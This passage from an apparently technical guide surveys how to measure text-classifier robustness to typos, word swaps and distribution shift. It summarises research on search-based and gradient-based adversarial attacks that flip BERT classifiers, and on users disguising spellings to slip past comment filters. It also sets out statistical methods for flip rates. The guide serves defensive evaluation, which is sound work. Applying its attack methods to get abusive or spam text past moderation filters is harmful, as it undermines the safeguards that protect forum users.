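The third row is close to the pattern in the French spelling tests, where low-margin answers accounted for most of the flips. (The third and fourth rows assume that edits are independent within each group of texts.) The first row would require flips to spread more evenly than chance, which seems unlikely. So 64% is probably too high for a search over these 50 edits. Real attackers often do better than that, because they can choose from far more than 50 edits and combine several.

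Other measures fall between the two extremes. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) trains image classifiers to be right under most changes instead of all. An operator could apply the idea to text by measuring the share of texts for which at least 5 of the 50 edits flip the decision. That share would be zero in the first row of the table, about 10% in the fourth and 2% in the last.

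### One or two letters

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, ran such a search on a BERT classifier fine-tuned on film-review sentences from the same source as SST-2. Their program could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. It never changed the first or last letter of a word, and it skipped very common words and those with fewer than four letters. For a one-letter attack, it tried each permitted edit in turn until the decision flipped.

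| Permitted edits | Accuracy after one edit (%) | Accuracy after two edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| Swap | 64.1 | 47.4 |
| Drop | 59.2 | 39.9 |
| Keyboard neighbour | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| Add | 46.2 | 26.4 |
| Any of the four | 45.8 | 24.6 |

For two edits, the program kept the single edit that had lowered the classifier's confidence most, then searched the remaining words for a second. It didn't try every pair, so the true worst-case accuracy could be lower than the table shows. The attacker needs only one wrong answer per sentence, so accuracy can fall to 24.6% even though guessing once per sentence would get about half of them right. A classifier that guessed afresh on each edited version would also soon give a wrong answer.

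The misspellings rarely changed the meaning. When people checked the reviews, they found the original sentiment in 48 of 50 successfully attacked ones and 49 of 50 unedited ones.

A single edit, found by search, turned correct decisions into errors on 44.5% of all test texts, or 49% of the texts that were classified correctly before the edit. Either figure can be called the "attack success rate". Li and colleagues divide by all test texts, while the single-word study described below divides by only the correctly classified ones.

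In the FLUKE tests on SST-2, by contrast, spelling edits that were not chosen for their effect changed only 2.7% of fine-tuned models' decisions. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different edits and separately trained models, but most of the gap surely comes from the search for edits that change decisions.

The same comparison shows that the independence assumption is far from true. There are about 200 ways to add a letter inside "beautiful" alone, so a sentence can easily have a thousand permitted edits. If each edit independently had a 2.7% chance of working, the search would succeed on practically every sentence, but it succeeded on about half.

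A model's vulnerability to attack also depends on how many distinct inputs an attacker can produce. Pruthi and colleagues also attacked an older kind of model that reads whole words and replaces every unknown word with the same placeholder. Most misspellings of "beautiful" look identical to that model, whereas BERT's tokenizer turns them into many different sequences of tokens. The word-based model was less accurate than BERT on clean text, at 79.2%, but more accurate after one edit found by search, at 58.6%. An operator worried about attacks would have chosen the wrong model by comparing accuracy on clean text.

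### Predicting which edit will work

An attacker with access to the model's parameters doesn't have to try every edit. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the model's own gradients to predict which ones would work. Let J be the loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, estimates how sensitive J is to every possible character at every position. The estimated effect of replacing character a with character b is then

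change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where both terms refer to the same position in the text. The program picks the replacement with the largest estimated increase. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, testing every replacement would take about 14,000 runs of the model. HotFlip needs one run forward and one backward to choose the first edit. To find several edits that work together, it keeps the ten most promising combinations at each step.

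HotFlip attacked a classifier that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. The classifier mislabelled 8.27% of unedited stories, but the attack succeeded 98.16% of the time. It could change up to 10% of the characters in a story, but needed to change only 4.18% on average. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label of a story about Soweto from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95% confidence). People's median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% when they read the altered text.

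Ebrahimi and colleagues then tried replacing whole words in film reviews. To try to preserve the meaning, they required each new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and very similar to it in the model's word vectors. Under these rules, they could flip the classifier's decision on only 41 reviews with one or two replacements, about 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

### One word

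Replacing one word is much more effective under looser rules. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, define two measures of how easily this overturns a classifier's correct decisions. The first is the flipping power of a word w:

κ(w) = share of correctly classified texts that w can overturn

A word can overturn a text if replacing a single word of the text with it makes the classifier's label wrong. For each word, κ is the share of texts it can overturn. The robustness of the whole classifier, ρ, is the share of text-and-word pairs in which the word cannot overturn the text, which equals 1 minus the average of κ over the vocabulary.

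The researchers calculated both measures exactly for two BERT classifiers by trying every word at every position, which took 197 hours of processor time for news and 115 for film reviews. They also built an attack that uses the 50 words with the greatest flipping power. An attempt counts as successful only if a sentence-similarity score stays above 0.8.

| | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
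| Share of texts that 95% of words can overturn, at minimum | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Share of texts that the strongest 0.1% of words can overturn, at most | 38.7% | 49.4% |
| Robustness ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |
| Success rate of the attack | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Successful attacks that kept the label, according to annotators | 87% | 93% |

For film reviews, a ρ of 83.8% means that a word picked at random from the vocabulary has a 16.2% chance of flipping the classifier's decision on a review when placed at some position. A search over only 50 strong words flipped the decision on 93.5% of reviews. The ρ figure comes from training texts and the search result from test texts. An operator who saw only the ρ figure might think the classifier fairly safe from attack.

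Neither κ nor ρ accounts for meaning. Replacing "great" with "terrible" counts against the classifier even if the new label is right, so 1 − ρ isn't a flip rate. The annotators' checks on the attack are more informative. If the texts they saw were typical, the attack caused genuine flips on roughly 87% of the correctly classified film reviews and 72% of the news stories.

A search for edits that flip a classifier's decision tends to select edits that change the meaning, because a good classifier responds to those. In the same study, annotators judged that only 69% of the film reviews altered by TextFooler, an earlier attack, kept their label. Up to 31% of the attack's apparent successes may therefore have been correct decisions by the classifier. People need to check the successful attacks themselves, because a random sample of candidate edits would understate how often the selected edits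 change the meaning.

HotFlip's 2% and this attack's 93.5% both come from changing one or two words in a film review, but the two tests used different classifiers and permitted different changes. HotFlip allowed only close substitutes for each word, while the later attack allowed any of 50 words if the whole sentence still scored as similar. A worst-case error rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of S(x), the set of permitted changes.

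High accuracy doesn't protect a classifier from attack. When Xu and colleagues tested BERT on four datasets, the hate-speech classifier had the highest accuracy on unedited text, at 94.5%, but the lowest estimated ρ, at 72.6%. The attack succeeded on 92.1% of the texts this classifier had labeled correctly.

### When many users disguise their words

Many people change their spelling because they know a filter exists, a case that falls between typos and attacks. Pruthi and colleagues give the examples of spammers who misspell words to reach an inbox and online communities that do so to avoid censorship. The studies of disguised wording in English and Korean concern the same behaviour.

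These writers choose their spellings deliberately, but few of them run a search. They copy a spelling that seems to work for others and may try again if the comment disappears. To the operator, this looks like ordinary input in which some spellings have become more common, so the right measure is the average error on current comments, as for any other shift.

In an adversarial attack, the distribution of inputs depends on the classifier. Suppose that 50 of a site's 1,000 abusive comments are disguised and the filter misses 40% of those, or 20 comments. If users notice which spellings get through and disguise 300 comments a month later, the filter misses 120, even though its error rate on disguised comments hasn't changed. If the operator then teaches the filter the popular spellings, users will probably move to new ones. The updated filter would do well on a test set collected before the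 update, but it might not do well on the next month's comments.

Users collectively and gradually find spellings that get past the filter, because people see and copy the ones that survive. An operator can track these changes by sampling new comments after each update. The samples must include comments the filter let through, because the removed ones show only the disguises that failed.

### Is an attack a kind of distribution shift?

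Li and colleagues argue that an adversarial attack is a kind of covariate shift, like a change of topic or source, because it draws texts from a shifted distribution that surrounds the original one.

The mathematics supports them. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, compare several definitions of error under attack and give conditions under which they agree. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) includes a proof of one such result, which for edited texts amounts to

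average over P of the worst error in S(x) = worst average error over all nearby Q

A nearby Q is any distribution made by replacing each original text x with a version from its set S(x). No such Q can do more damage to a text than its worst version does, so the right side can't exceed the left. The Q that always picks the worst version reaches that limit, so the two sides are equal.

Worst-case error is therefore an upper bound on the average error under any ordinary variation that stays within S(x). But this bound can be too high to be useful. For the BERT classifier that Pruthi and colleagues attacked, the worst-case error for one edit was 54.2%, far higher than ordinary typos would cause.

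*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) extends the ceiling to shifts in which some texts change by more than the attack allows:

error under shift ≤ worst-case error for changes up to size R + μ/R

Here μ measures how far the new distribution is from the old one. Suppose μ is 0.2 letter edits per text and R is 2. The same BERT classifier had a worst-case error of at least 75.4% for two edits, so the upper bound on its error under this shift is at least 85.4%, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing.

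Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) make a related case using images in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They consider a small colour image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, and calculate that if a linear classifier gets 1% of randomly noisy versions of it wrong, there must be an error more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy version. Several neural networks came close to this prediction. On this account, an attack finds errors that the ordinary error rate already implied. The 50 edits are a loose counterpart in text, because a small error rate over many possible edits often means that at least one of them causes an error.

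The opposing view is that an attack is a separate problem because an opponent chooses the inputs. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a game in which the attacker moves after seeing the model. Nobody can collect the worst-case input distribution, Q, in advance, because it depends on the classifier and can change with every repair. A sample of ordinary reviews can be collected in advance, since customers make the same typos whichever model the shop runs.

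Image experiments give this view some support. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models and found that robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, often carried over little or not at all to new collections of unedited photographs. Nearly identical frames from the same video were a partial exception. On these, models trained against attacks lost less accuracy than their accuracy on standard images would predict, but they were usually less accurate overall than the models they were based on.

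Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared ordinary and adversarial errors on an artificial image task. Ordinary errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes, where people also struggle, while attacks produced obvious mistakes almost everywhere. When they restricted attacks to images that could naturally occur in the task, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and those that remained resembled ordinary errors. If text behaves the same way, the difference between ordinary variation and an attack depends largely on whether the attacker can submit text that no customer would write.

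Li and colleagues warn that robustness to attacks may be a poor guide to how a classifier performs in realistic use, because the search for an attack can produce texts that hardly ever occur. This is compatible with the view that an attack is mathematically a distribution shift, since a classifier that withstands one shift may not withstand another.

### Do the two kinds of robustness go together?

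Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested whether robustness to attacks and robustness to distribution shift are related in three prompted models: Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 13 billion, and Mixtral. They applied one method designed for attacks and another designed for shift, then measured each model on two benchmarks for each kind of robustness. They report no clear relation between the two for the smaller Llama model, a negative relation for the larger one, and a positive relation for Mixtral.

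These results are weaker than they sound. The reported "correlation" is the slope of a line through a few data points, with only three or four repair settings per benchmark. The researchers also rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, so a gap of a few points between the lowest and highest scores counts as much as a gap of 20. They acknowledge that one poor result strongly influenced the negative slope.

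The unscaled accuracies are more informative. The table covers the two sentiment benchmarks, with changes from the unrepaired model in percentage points. In the first benchmark, the attacks altered the instruction's wording. The second consists of 300 reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop.

| Model | Repair designed for | Under attack | Flipkart reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Attacks | −9.2 | +6.0 |
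| Llama 2 7B | Shift | −0.4 | −4.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Attacks | −19.1 | +4.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | Shift | +3.5 | −0.5 |
| Mixtral | Attacks | +5.3 | +4.0 |
| Mixtral | Shift | −11.0 | +4.3 |

Accuracy moved in opposite directions in four of the six rows, including one for Mixtral. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, the models are old, and an attack on the instruction differs from an attack on the review itself, so the study can't establish how the two kinds of robustness relate in general. But this pattern would be surprising if success on one test reliably brought success on the other, so an operator shouldn't substitute one test for the other.

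### Choosing the test

Whether to measure errors on ordinary variation or search for changes that flip the decision depends on who gains from a wrong decision and how many times that person can try. If nobody gains, as when a shop sorts reviews to find faulty products, the operator should measure average error and flip rate on the changes customers make, in the same proportions. A search would mostly find typos that no customer will make.

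If many users each gain a little from evading the filter, as with insults on a public forum, the operator should measure average error on recent comments and measure it again after every update.

If someone has enough to gain to keep trying, as a spammer or an organised campaign of abuse does, the operator needs a worst-case test that searches for edits that flip the classifier's decision. The search should use the knowledge and number of tries available to a real opponent. If the site suspends an account after five rejected comments, for example, a sensible starting point is five tries multiplied by the number of accounts one person can open. People should then check that the successful edits kept the meaning of the original text.

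Li and colleagues would also include uses where a single error could be disastrous, even without an attacker, because a rare text can then matter as much as a common one.

One system may need more than one of these tests. On a forum with determined abusers, a worst-case search is the right test for missed abuse. Few people try to get their own harmless comments removed, so the operator should test for false flags by measuring the average error on ordinary comments, including those written in dialect and those that quote abuse to object to it.

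## Building a test of small changes and reading its results

To find out how often typos or casual wording change a classifier's decisions, an operator needs pairs of texts: an original and a changed version that readers would label the same way. Software can make a thousand changed versions very quickly. Most of the work goes into choosing texts and edits that resemble real input, and into checking that the edits kept the labels. The steps are:

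1. Draw a random sample of texts from actual use.
2. Compare the sample with the training texts, if they are available.
3. Choose the kinds of edit and how often to make them.
4. Make an edited version of each text.
5. Have people label both versions without knowing which is which.
6. Run the classifier on the originals twice, then on the edited versions.
7. Count the changed decisions in each direction and work out the uncertainty.

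This procedure measures flip rate and accuracy drop under ordinary variation. Testing against people who deliberately try to fool the classifier also requires a worst-case search for edits that flip its decisions.

### Choosing the texts

Testing on the first few hundred texts in a file instead of a random sample can skew the results. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, compared 41 language models on sorting requests by what the user wants, using the first 500 texts from most datasets. In a set of airline questions, the most common label covered 74.6% of those texts but 70.8% of the full set, so the scores on that set were probably a little too high. The skew can be worse in live traffic, where the first 500 comments of a day might all come from one argument.

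A random sample can also contain too few texts from a small group. If 2% of a shop's reviews are in Singlish, a random sample of 1,000 reviews will have about 20 in Singlish. The shop can collect extra Singlish reviews, report their results separately, and weight them at 2% in any overall figure.

### Comparing the sample with the training texts

*Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, a 2023 paper, splits the difference between new texts and training texts into vocabulary, structural and semantic drift. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) defines vocabulary drift for a text x as

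V(x) = −(1/n) Σ log f(w)

The sum runs over the n content words in x (mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), and f(w) is the share of content words in the training texts that are w. Suppose that "battery" makes up 1 in 500 content words in a set of headphone reviews, "drains" 1 in 5,000 and "fast" 1 in 1,000. With natural logarithms, "Battery drains fast" scores 7.2. If "grinder" makes up 1 in 50,000 and "clogs" 1 in 100,000, "Grinder clogs fast" scores 9.7. A word that never occurs in the training texts would make the score infinite, so in practice you assign it a small made-up frequency. Most misspellings are rare or unseen, so typos raise the score too.

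Structural drift measures how much a text's grammatical structure differs from that of the training texts, regardless of the words used. Software tags each word with its part of speech, and a simple model trained on the tags of the training texts predicts each tag from the four before it. The worse the model's predictions, the higher the drift. "The student ate the sandwich" and "A sandwich was eaten by a student" have nearly the same content words but different structures.

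Semantic drift measures how much the meanings of words in a new text differ from their meanings in the training texts, as when "sick" means "very cool" in "That salamander is sick!" For each content word that occurs in both, a pretrained language model produces a vector for every use. Semantic drift is the average distance between a word's vectors from the new text and its vectors from the training texts.

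The researchers tested these measures on Amazon reviews. They trained sentiment classifiers on reviews from one of 43 product categories, or from one year between 2001 and 2015, and tested them on other categories or later years. They then used labelled reviews from the original category or year to fit a formula that uses a review's drift to predict whether the classifier will label it correctly. They averaged those predictions over a new set of reviews to predict the classifier's accuracy on that set.

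In the table, assuming that accuracy stays the same gives an error of 100%, and lower is better. The ranking score shows how well a measure separates the reviews that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Error in predicted accuracy, other products | Error in predicted accuracy, later years | Ranking score, other products | Ranking score, later years |
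|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary drift | 51.8% | 105.8% | 0.570 | 0.571 |
| Structural drift | 91.4% | 146.1% | 0.575 | 0.581 |
| Semantic drift | 58.4% | 110.4% | 0.591 | 0.586 |
| All three together | 52.4% | 84.8% | 0.601 | 0.596 |
| Distance inside the fine-tuned classifier | 81.9% | 236.7% | 0.822 | 0.834 |

Together, the three drift measures roughly halved the prediction error for new products but reduced it by only 15% for later years. They were barely better than chance at identifying individual reviews that a classifier gets wrong. The last row uses the average distance between a new review and the training reviews in the classifier's internal representation. This distance was much better at identifying those reviews, but its predictions of accuracy over time had more than twice the error of assuming no change.

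An operator can use drift to decide which products to sample more heavily, but not as a replacement for labelled texts. Drift measures are calculated only from the texts, so they will not change if the shop starts counting three-star reviews as negative.

### Generated edits or real variation

Generated edits isolate one change at a time and work on any text, but they include only the changes somebody thought of. Texts written by people can also include changes nobody anticipated, but they rarely come in matched pairs, so they can usually be used to measure a drop in accuracy but not a flip rate.

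The shop can get pairs from real variation by taking reviews in which customers made typos and asking someone to correct only the spelling. The corrected text serves as the original and the customer's text as the edited version. These pairs contain the mistakes customers make, in the right proportions, but correcting the reviews by hand takes time.

If software generates the edits, it helps if the software can reproduce them, so that two teams can run the same test and compare their figures. Most of the edits in Tran's *perturber* always produce the same result from the same text, settings and seed (a number that fixes the random choices). Sixteen of the edits, including the paraphrases, use a language model and can vary from call to call, so the team should save the texts they produce.

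### Random or realistic typos

Many test programs insert typos at random, which produces mistakes that few people would make. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a more realistic generator called MULTYPO. The user sets the typo rate, such as one for every ten words. The program is more likely to alter longer words, never changes the first letter, and leaves numbers alone so that a typo can't change the facts. It replaces, drops, swaps or adds a letter. It replaces a letter only with one from a neighbouring key in the same row, and swaps only letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. Adding a letter is about half as likely as each of the other mistakes.

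The researchers asked people whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. In English, people said yes, on average, for 10.0 of the 15 sentences with MULTYPO typos and 4.8 of the 15 with random typos. They found MULTYPO's typos clearly more natural than random ones in 11 of 12 languages, all except Arabic. MULTYPO's typos looked less natural when the typo rate rose from 10% to 40% or 70%.

Using realistic typos instead of random ones doesn't necessarily change a test's result. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the model scored about the same with both kinds of typos. On mathematics and reading comprehension, random typos lowered scores clearly more than realistic ones did.

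The researchers also tested another model, Gemma 3 4B, using typos taken from real corrections in Wikipedia's edit history. With a typo rate of 10%, it scored 55.8 on XNLI with MULTYPO typos, 57.7 with Wikipedia's and 56.3 with random ones. On mathematics, with a rate of 40%, the scores were 42.7, 36.2 and 26.0, in the same order. The gap between MULTYPO and Wikipedia may come partly from the Wikipedia data, because some of its changes replace a word with one of a different meaning.

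For a classifier, then, the number of typos may matter more than how natural they look. But XNLI isn't a sentiment task, and the lack of a clear difference doesn't prove there is none. MULTYPO is still a sensible choice because it takes no more effort to run than a random generator, but it imitates only physical keyboards. Phones often correct a typo into the wrong real word, so a shop whose customers write on phones should also test errors like "grate" for "great".

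### Labels that should stay and labels that should change

A test made only of label-preserving edits can't detect when a model ignores changes that should affect its output. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method that combines three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a small set of simple, labelled texts, such as plain negations. An invariance test makes a label-preserving edit, which should leave the decision unchanged. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction. The table applies the last two to an invented review, "The sound is terrible."

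| Edited review | What should happen | Sign of an error |
|---|---|---|
| "The sound is terribel." | Label stays negative | Label changes (a flip) |
| "The sound is excellent." | Label becomes positive | Label stays negative (insensitivity) |
| "The sound is terrible and the strap broke." | Chance of positive doesn't rise | Chance of positive rises |

Invariance and directional tests compare a model's outputs before and after a change to the text, so they work on texts that nobody has labelled. In a user study in *Beyond Accuracy*, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment system also found new bugs in a model it had already tested extensively. These results show that the method is good at finding faults, but not how often customers run into them, because hand-written tests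 don't reflect how often such inputs occur in real use.

Operators can take some tests from published research. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) drew on earlier research to collect 191 rules for how a model's outputs should relate to each other when its input changes. They implemented 36 of them in software and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models.

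Label-changing edits can also be automated. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) describes edits that change the correct label in a predictable way, such as turning "I love pizza" into "I hate pizza". The same edit can preserve the label in one task and change it in another. Inserting a random word usually leaves a news story's topic alone, but it can change the label in a grammaticality task by making a sentence ungrammatical. A team therefore has to check again for each classifier which edits change the label.

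In tests on BERT classifiers, the label-changing edits exposed the most errors on five of six datasets. Some of these edits joined two texts with different labels, and the model had to recognise both labels. The researchers argue that such texts are fair tests because training on them improved accuracy on ordinary texts. That argument is weak for a shop, since a text can be useful in training and still be unlike anything a customer would write. Swapping an opinion word for its opposite, or removing a "not", makes a more realistic test. HateCheck's pairs of hateful and harmless wording serve the same purpose for a comment filter.

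### Checking the labels blind

Annotators should see original and edited texts in random order, with nothing to mark the edited ones. Ideally nobody sees both versions of the same text, because people may give two similar texts the same label without reading the second closely. FLUKE's annotators labelled edited sentences without knowing the original labels. If most annotators give the edited version a different label from the original, the pair moves from the label-preserving test to the label-changing one.

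Skipping this step can badly distort the flip rate. Suppose an edit accidentally reverses the meaning of 20 reviews in 1,000, and the classifier correctly changes its decision on all 20. Suppose it also flips on 2% of the other 980, or about 20. The flip rate would appear to be 4%, but half of the 40 changed decisions would be right. A check of 100 random pairs would find only about two with reversed meanings, and the team might reasonably decide that the edit was safe.

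If checking every pair costs too much, annotators can check all the pairs on which the decision changed, mixed with a similar number of pairs on which it didn't, so that they can't guess which is which.

A language model can filter out some bad edits first. The one Tran used as a judge accepted 67% of edits meant to preserve meaning, on average, and 15% of edits that altered the content. All of those edits started from six texts, so a team should compare any such model's decisions with human judgments on the team's own reviews before relying on it.

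### Running the original texts twice

Even at temperature 0, a prompted model can give the same input different labels on different runs. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the model's answer should in theory always be the same, but in practice this depends on the system.

*AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had three models sort German survey answers twice at temperature 0. Mistral NeMo repeated every label, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 had agreement scores of 0.94 to 0.99 out of 1. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a language model that judged scientific questions gave the same label on a second run only 93.3% to 96.7% of the time. Its labels were harder to tell apart than "positive" and "negative", but that much noise would hide the effect of an edit with a true flip rate of 2%.

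Accuracy can stay stable while individual labels change, so the team should count changed labels directly. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) ran several models five times at temperature 0 and found that the standard deviation of their scores never exceeded 0.008, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some labels could still have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with little effect on the scores.

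If 30 of 1,000 labels change between two runs of the original reviews, and 50 differ between the first run and a run of the edited versions, the edit probably accounts for about 20 of the 50. The subtraction is approximate because noise and edits tend to affect the same low-margin texts. Running each version several times and comparing the most common labels gives a cleaner result but takes more computation.

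Repeated runs can also stand in for the margin when a provider doesn't share the model's probabilities. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of British police logs, classified each text five times at a temperature of 0.7 to find those near the decision boundary. A text that gets "negative" three times and "positive" twice is clearly near the boundary. Five identical answers are weaker evidence that a text is far from it, since a model that picks "negative" 80% of the time will do so all five times on about a third of such texts.

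The prompt, including the label names, has to stay exactly the same throughout. *Historical Backtesting* reports that rewording its prompt without changing the meaning lowered agreement with the original labels to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7. Replacing the label names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions lowered it to between 0.55 and 0.57, and the model left one code unused.

### How uncertain a flip rate is

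A flip rate from 100 pairs is a rough estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed flip rate, n is the number of pairs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true flip rate.

| Flips | Pairs | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
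|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 4% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 4% | 3.0% to 5.4% |

With 4 flips in 100, the top of the range for the true rate is six times the bottom. Even with no flips in 100, the true rate could be 3.7%, or 370 changed decisions in every 10,000 affected reviews. The simpler Wald interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), works well for accuracies around 70%, which is how Ganesh and colleagues use it. For 0 flips in 100, however, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the classifier's decisions never flip.

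Both formulas assume that the pairs are independent. Ten edits to each of 100 reviews make 1,000 pairs, but a review with a small margin may flip under several of its edits, so the formulas underestimate the uncertainty. The simplest fix is to use 1,000 different reviews with one edit each.

### Whether an accuracy drop is real

To test whether an edit lowered accuracy, only the answers that changed between right and wrong matter. Suppose that 30 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

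(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

If the edit had no overall effect on accuracy, each of these changes would be equally likely to go in either direction. The probability, p, of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then be about 0.002, so chance is a poor explanation.

If the edit made 20 correct decisions wrong and 20 wrong decisions correct, the statistic would be zero even though 40 decisions had changed. McNemar's test therefore tests for a drop in accuracy and can't show that a classifier is stable. It also doesn't measure the size of the drop. A split of 30 to 10 gives the same p-value in 400 pairs as in 40,000, but accuracy falls by 5 percentage points in the first case and by 0.05 in the second.

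When few answers change, an exact calculation from the coin-toss model is safer than the formula. If 5 answers change in one direction and 3 in the other, the exact p-value is 0.73, so a 2-point drop in accuracy on 100 reviews could easily be due to chance.

Testing many edits makes false alarms more likely. With 17 harmless edits and a significance threshold of 0.05, about one will seem harmful by chance. A cautious correction is to divide the threshold by the number of edits, which gives about 0.003 here. The 30-to-10 result would still be significant.

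### Forty-one models and one set of typos

Ganesh and colleagues tested typos on 500 requests to a voice assistant, each with one of 60 possible labels. They report that typos lowered the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B by 1.3 percentage points, the smallest drop among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text. Accuracy fell by 11.7 points for Qwen2-7B, which had the highest accuracy on clean text, by 6.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and by 25.9 points for a 7B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's output.

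However, these four figures may be relative drops rather than percentage points. With 500 texts, any drop in percentage points must be a multiple of 0.2, and none of the four is. All four fit relative drops. For example, Qwen2.5-7B got 312 clean texts right, and losing 4 of them is a relative drop of 1.3%. Qwen2-7B got 359 right, and losing 42 is a relative drop of 11.7%. If the figures are relative, these two models lost 0.8 and 8.4 percentage points of accuracy, respectively.

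Whether the published drops are in percentage points or relative affects which model an operator would choose. If they are in percentage points, Qwen2.5-7B is slightly more accurate on misspelt requests, at 61.1% against 60.1% for Qwen2-7B. If they are relative, Qwen2-7B remains more accurate, at 63.4% against 61.6%. In both cases, Qwen2-7B loses a lot of accuracy despite scoring high on clean text.

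The researchers used a single random seed to make the typos, and they say the result for Qwen2.5-7B isn't a general guarantee. A net loss of 4 answers could easily be chance, and the lowest of 28 noisy figures is usually low partly by chance. A loss of 42 is much harder to attribute to chance, since McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.02 even if as many answers changed as the accuracy figures allow. But a different set of typos could produce a larger or smaller loss, so an operator should repeat the test with several seeds and report the spread.

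Changing the requests to lower case left the accuracy of all 28 models exactly the same. Altering 500 texts would surely have changed at least one model's accuracy, so the requests were most likely already in lower case. A test should record how many texts each edit altered and exclude unaltered texts from the flip rate.

These models also wrote their labels as free text, and the researchers counted unusable answers as wrong. One small reasoning model scored zero on clean text because it hit its 20-token limit before it reached an answer. Some of the drop in scores from typos may likewise come from answers the software couldn't read.

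The top models were hard to tell apart even on clean text. Ganesh and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the five most accurate, this time counting the requests that one model got right and the other got wrong. They found no significant difference in any of the ten comparisons. (The p-values they report, 0.14 to 0.34, can't cover all ten, since two of the models differ by a single request, which should give a value close to 1.)

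A model's sensitivity to small edits can therefore matter more when choosing between models than small differences in their accuracy on unedited text. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a broader test of language models, edits that preserved meaning lowered scores by up to about 21%. Tran cites another result from that research, in which a single kind of edit reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

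### What twelve examples can show

Tran's paper on *perturber* lists twelve multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge that language models answered correctly until an edit changed the wording slightly. When "What best describes skin?" became "Whaft best describeSS skin?", the answer changed from "flexible" to "brittle". When "of" became "off" in a question about which option is not a form of precipitation, the answer changed from wind to snow. The edits left the answer options alone, and a separate language model judged each pair of questions equivalent.

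The examples show that such edits can change an answer, but not how often they do. Tran picked three examples for each of four kinds of edit, all of them answers that went from right to wrong. Over all 1,172 questions, the average accuracy drop was 2.30 points for typos, 1.88 for stretched words such as "isss", 0.85 for confused words such as "off" and 0.34 for extra spaces. The drop for extra spaces amounts to a net loss of about four correct answers, but a reader who saw only the twelve examples might think extra spaces were as harmful as typos.

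The same problem arises when a team presents a few striking flips from its own classifier. These examples are useful for finding a cause, but anyone deciding whether to replace the classifier also needs to know how many pairs the team tested and how many didn't flip.

### Unrealistic rates

A test that misspells one word in five will find far more flipped decisions than typos in real customer reviews cause. A test that puts exactly one typo in each review can find too few, because real typos cluster in a few reviews written in a hurry, while most reviews have none.

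Suppose that 90% of reviews have no typos, 8% have one and 2% have five, and that the flip rate is 2% with one typo and 12% with five. Typos then change 0.08 × 2% + 0.02 × 12% = 0.40% of all decisions, and more than half of those changes come from the reviews with five typos. Testing with only one typo per review would give a flip rate of 2%, and applying that rate to the 10% of reviews that contain typos would give an estimate of only 0.20%.

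To avoid both mistakes, the team can read a few hundred recent reviews, count the typos in each and reproduce the same mix of counts in the test. If the typo generator accepts only a single rate, the team can run it at several rates and weight the results by how common each rate is in the real reviews.

### Totals that hide a weak group

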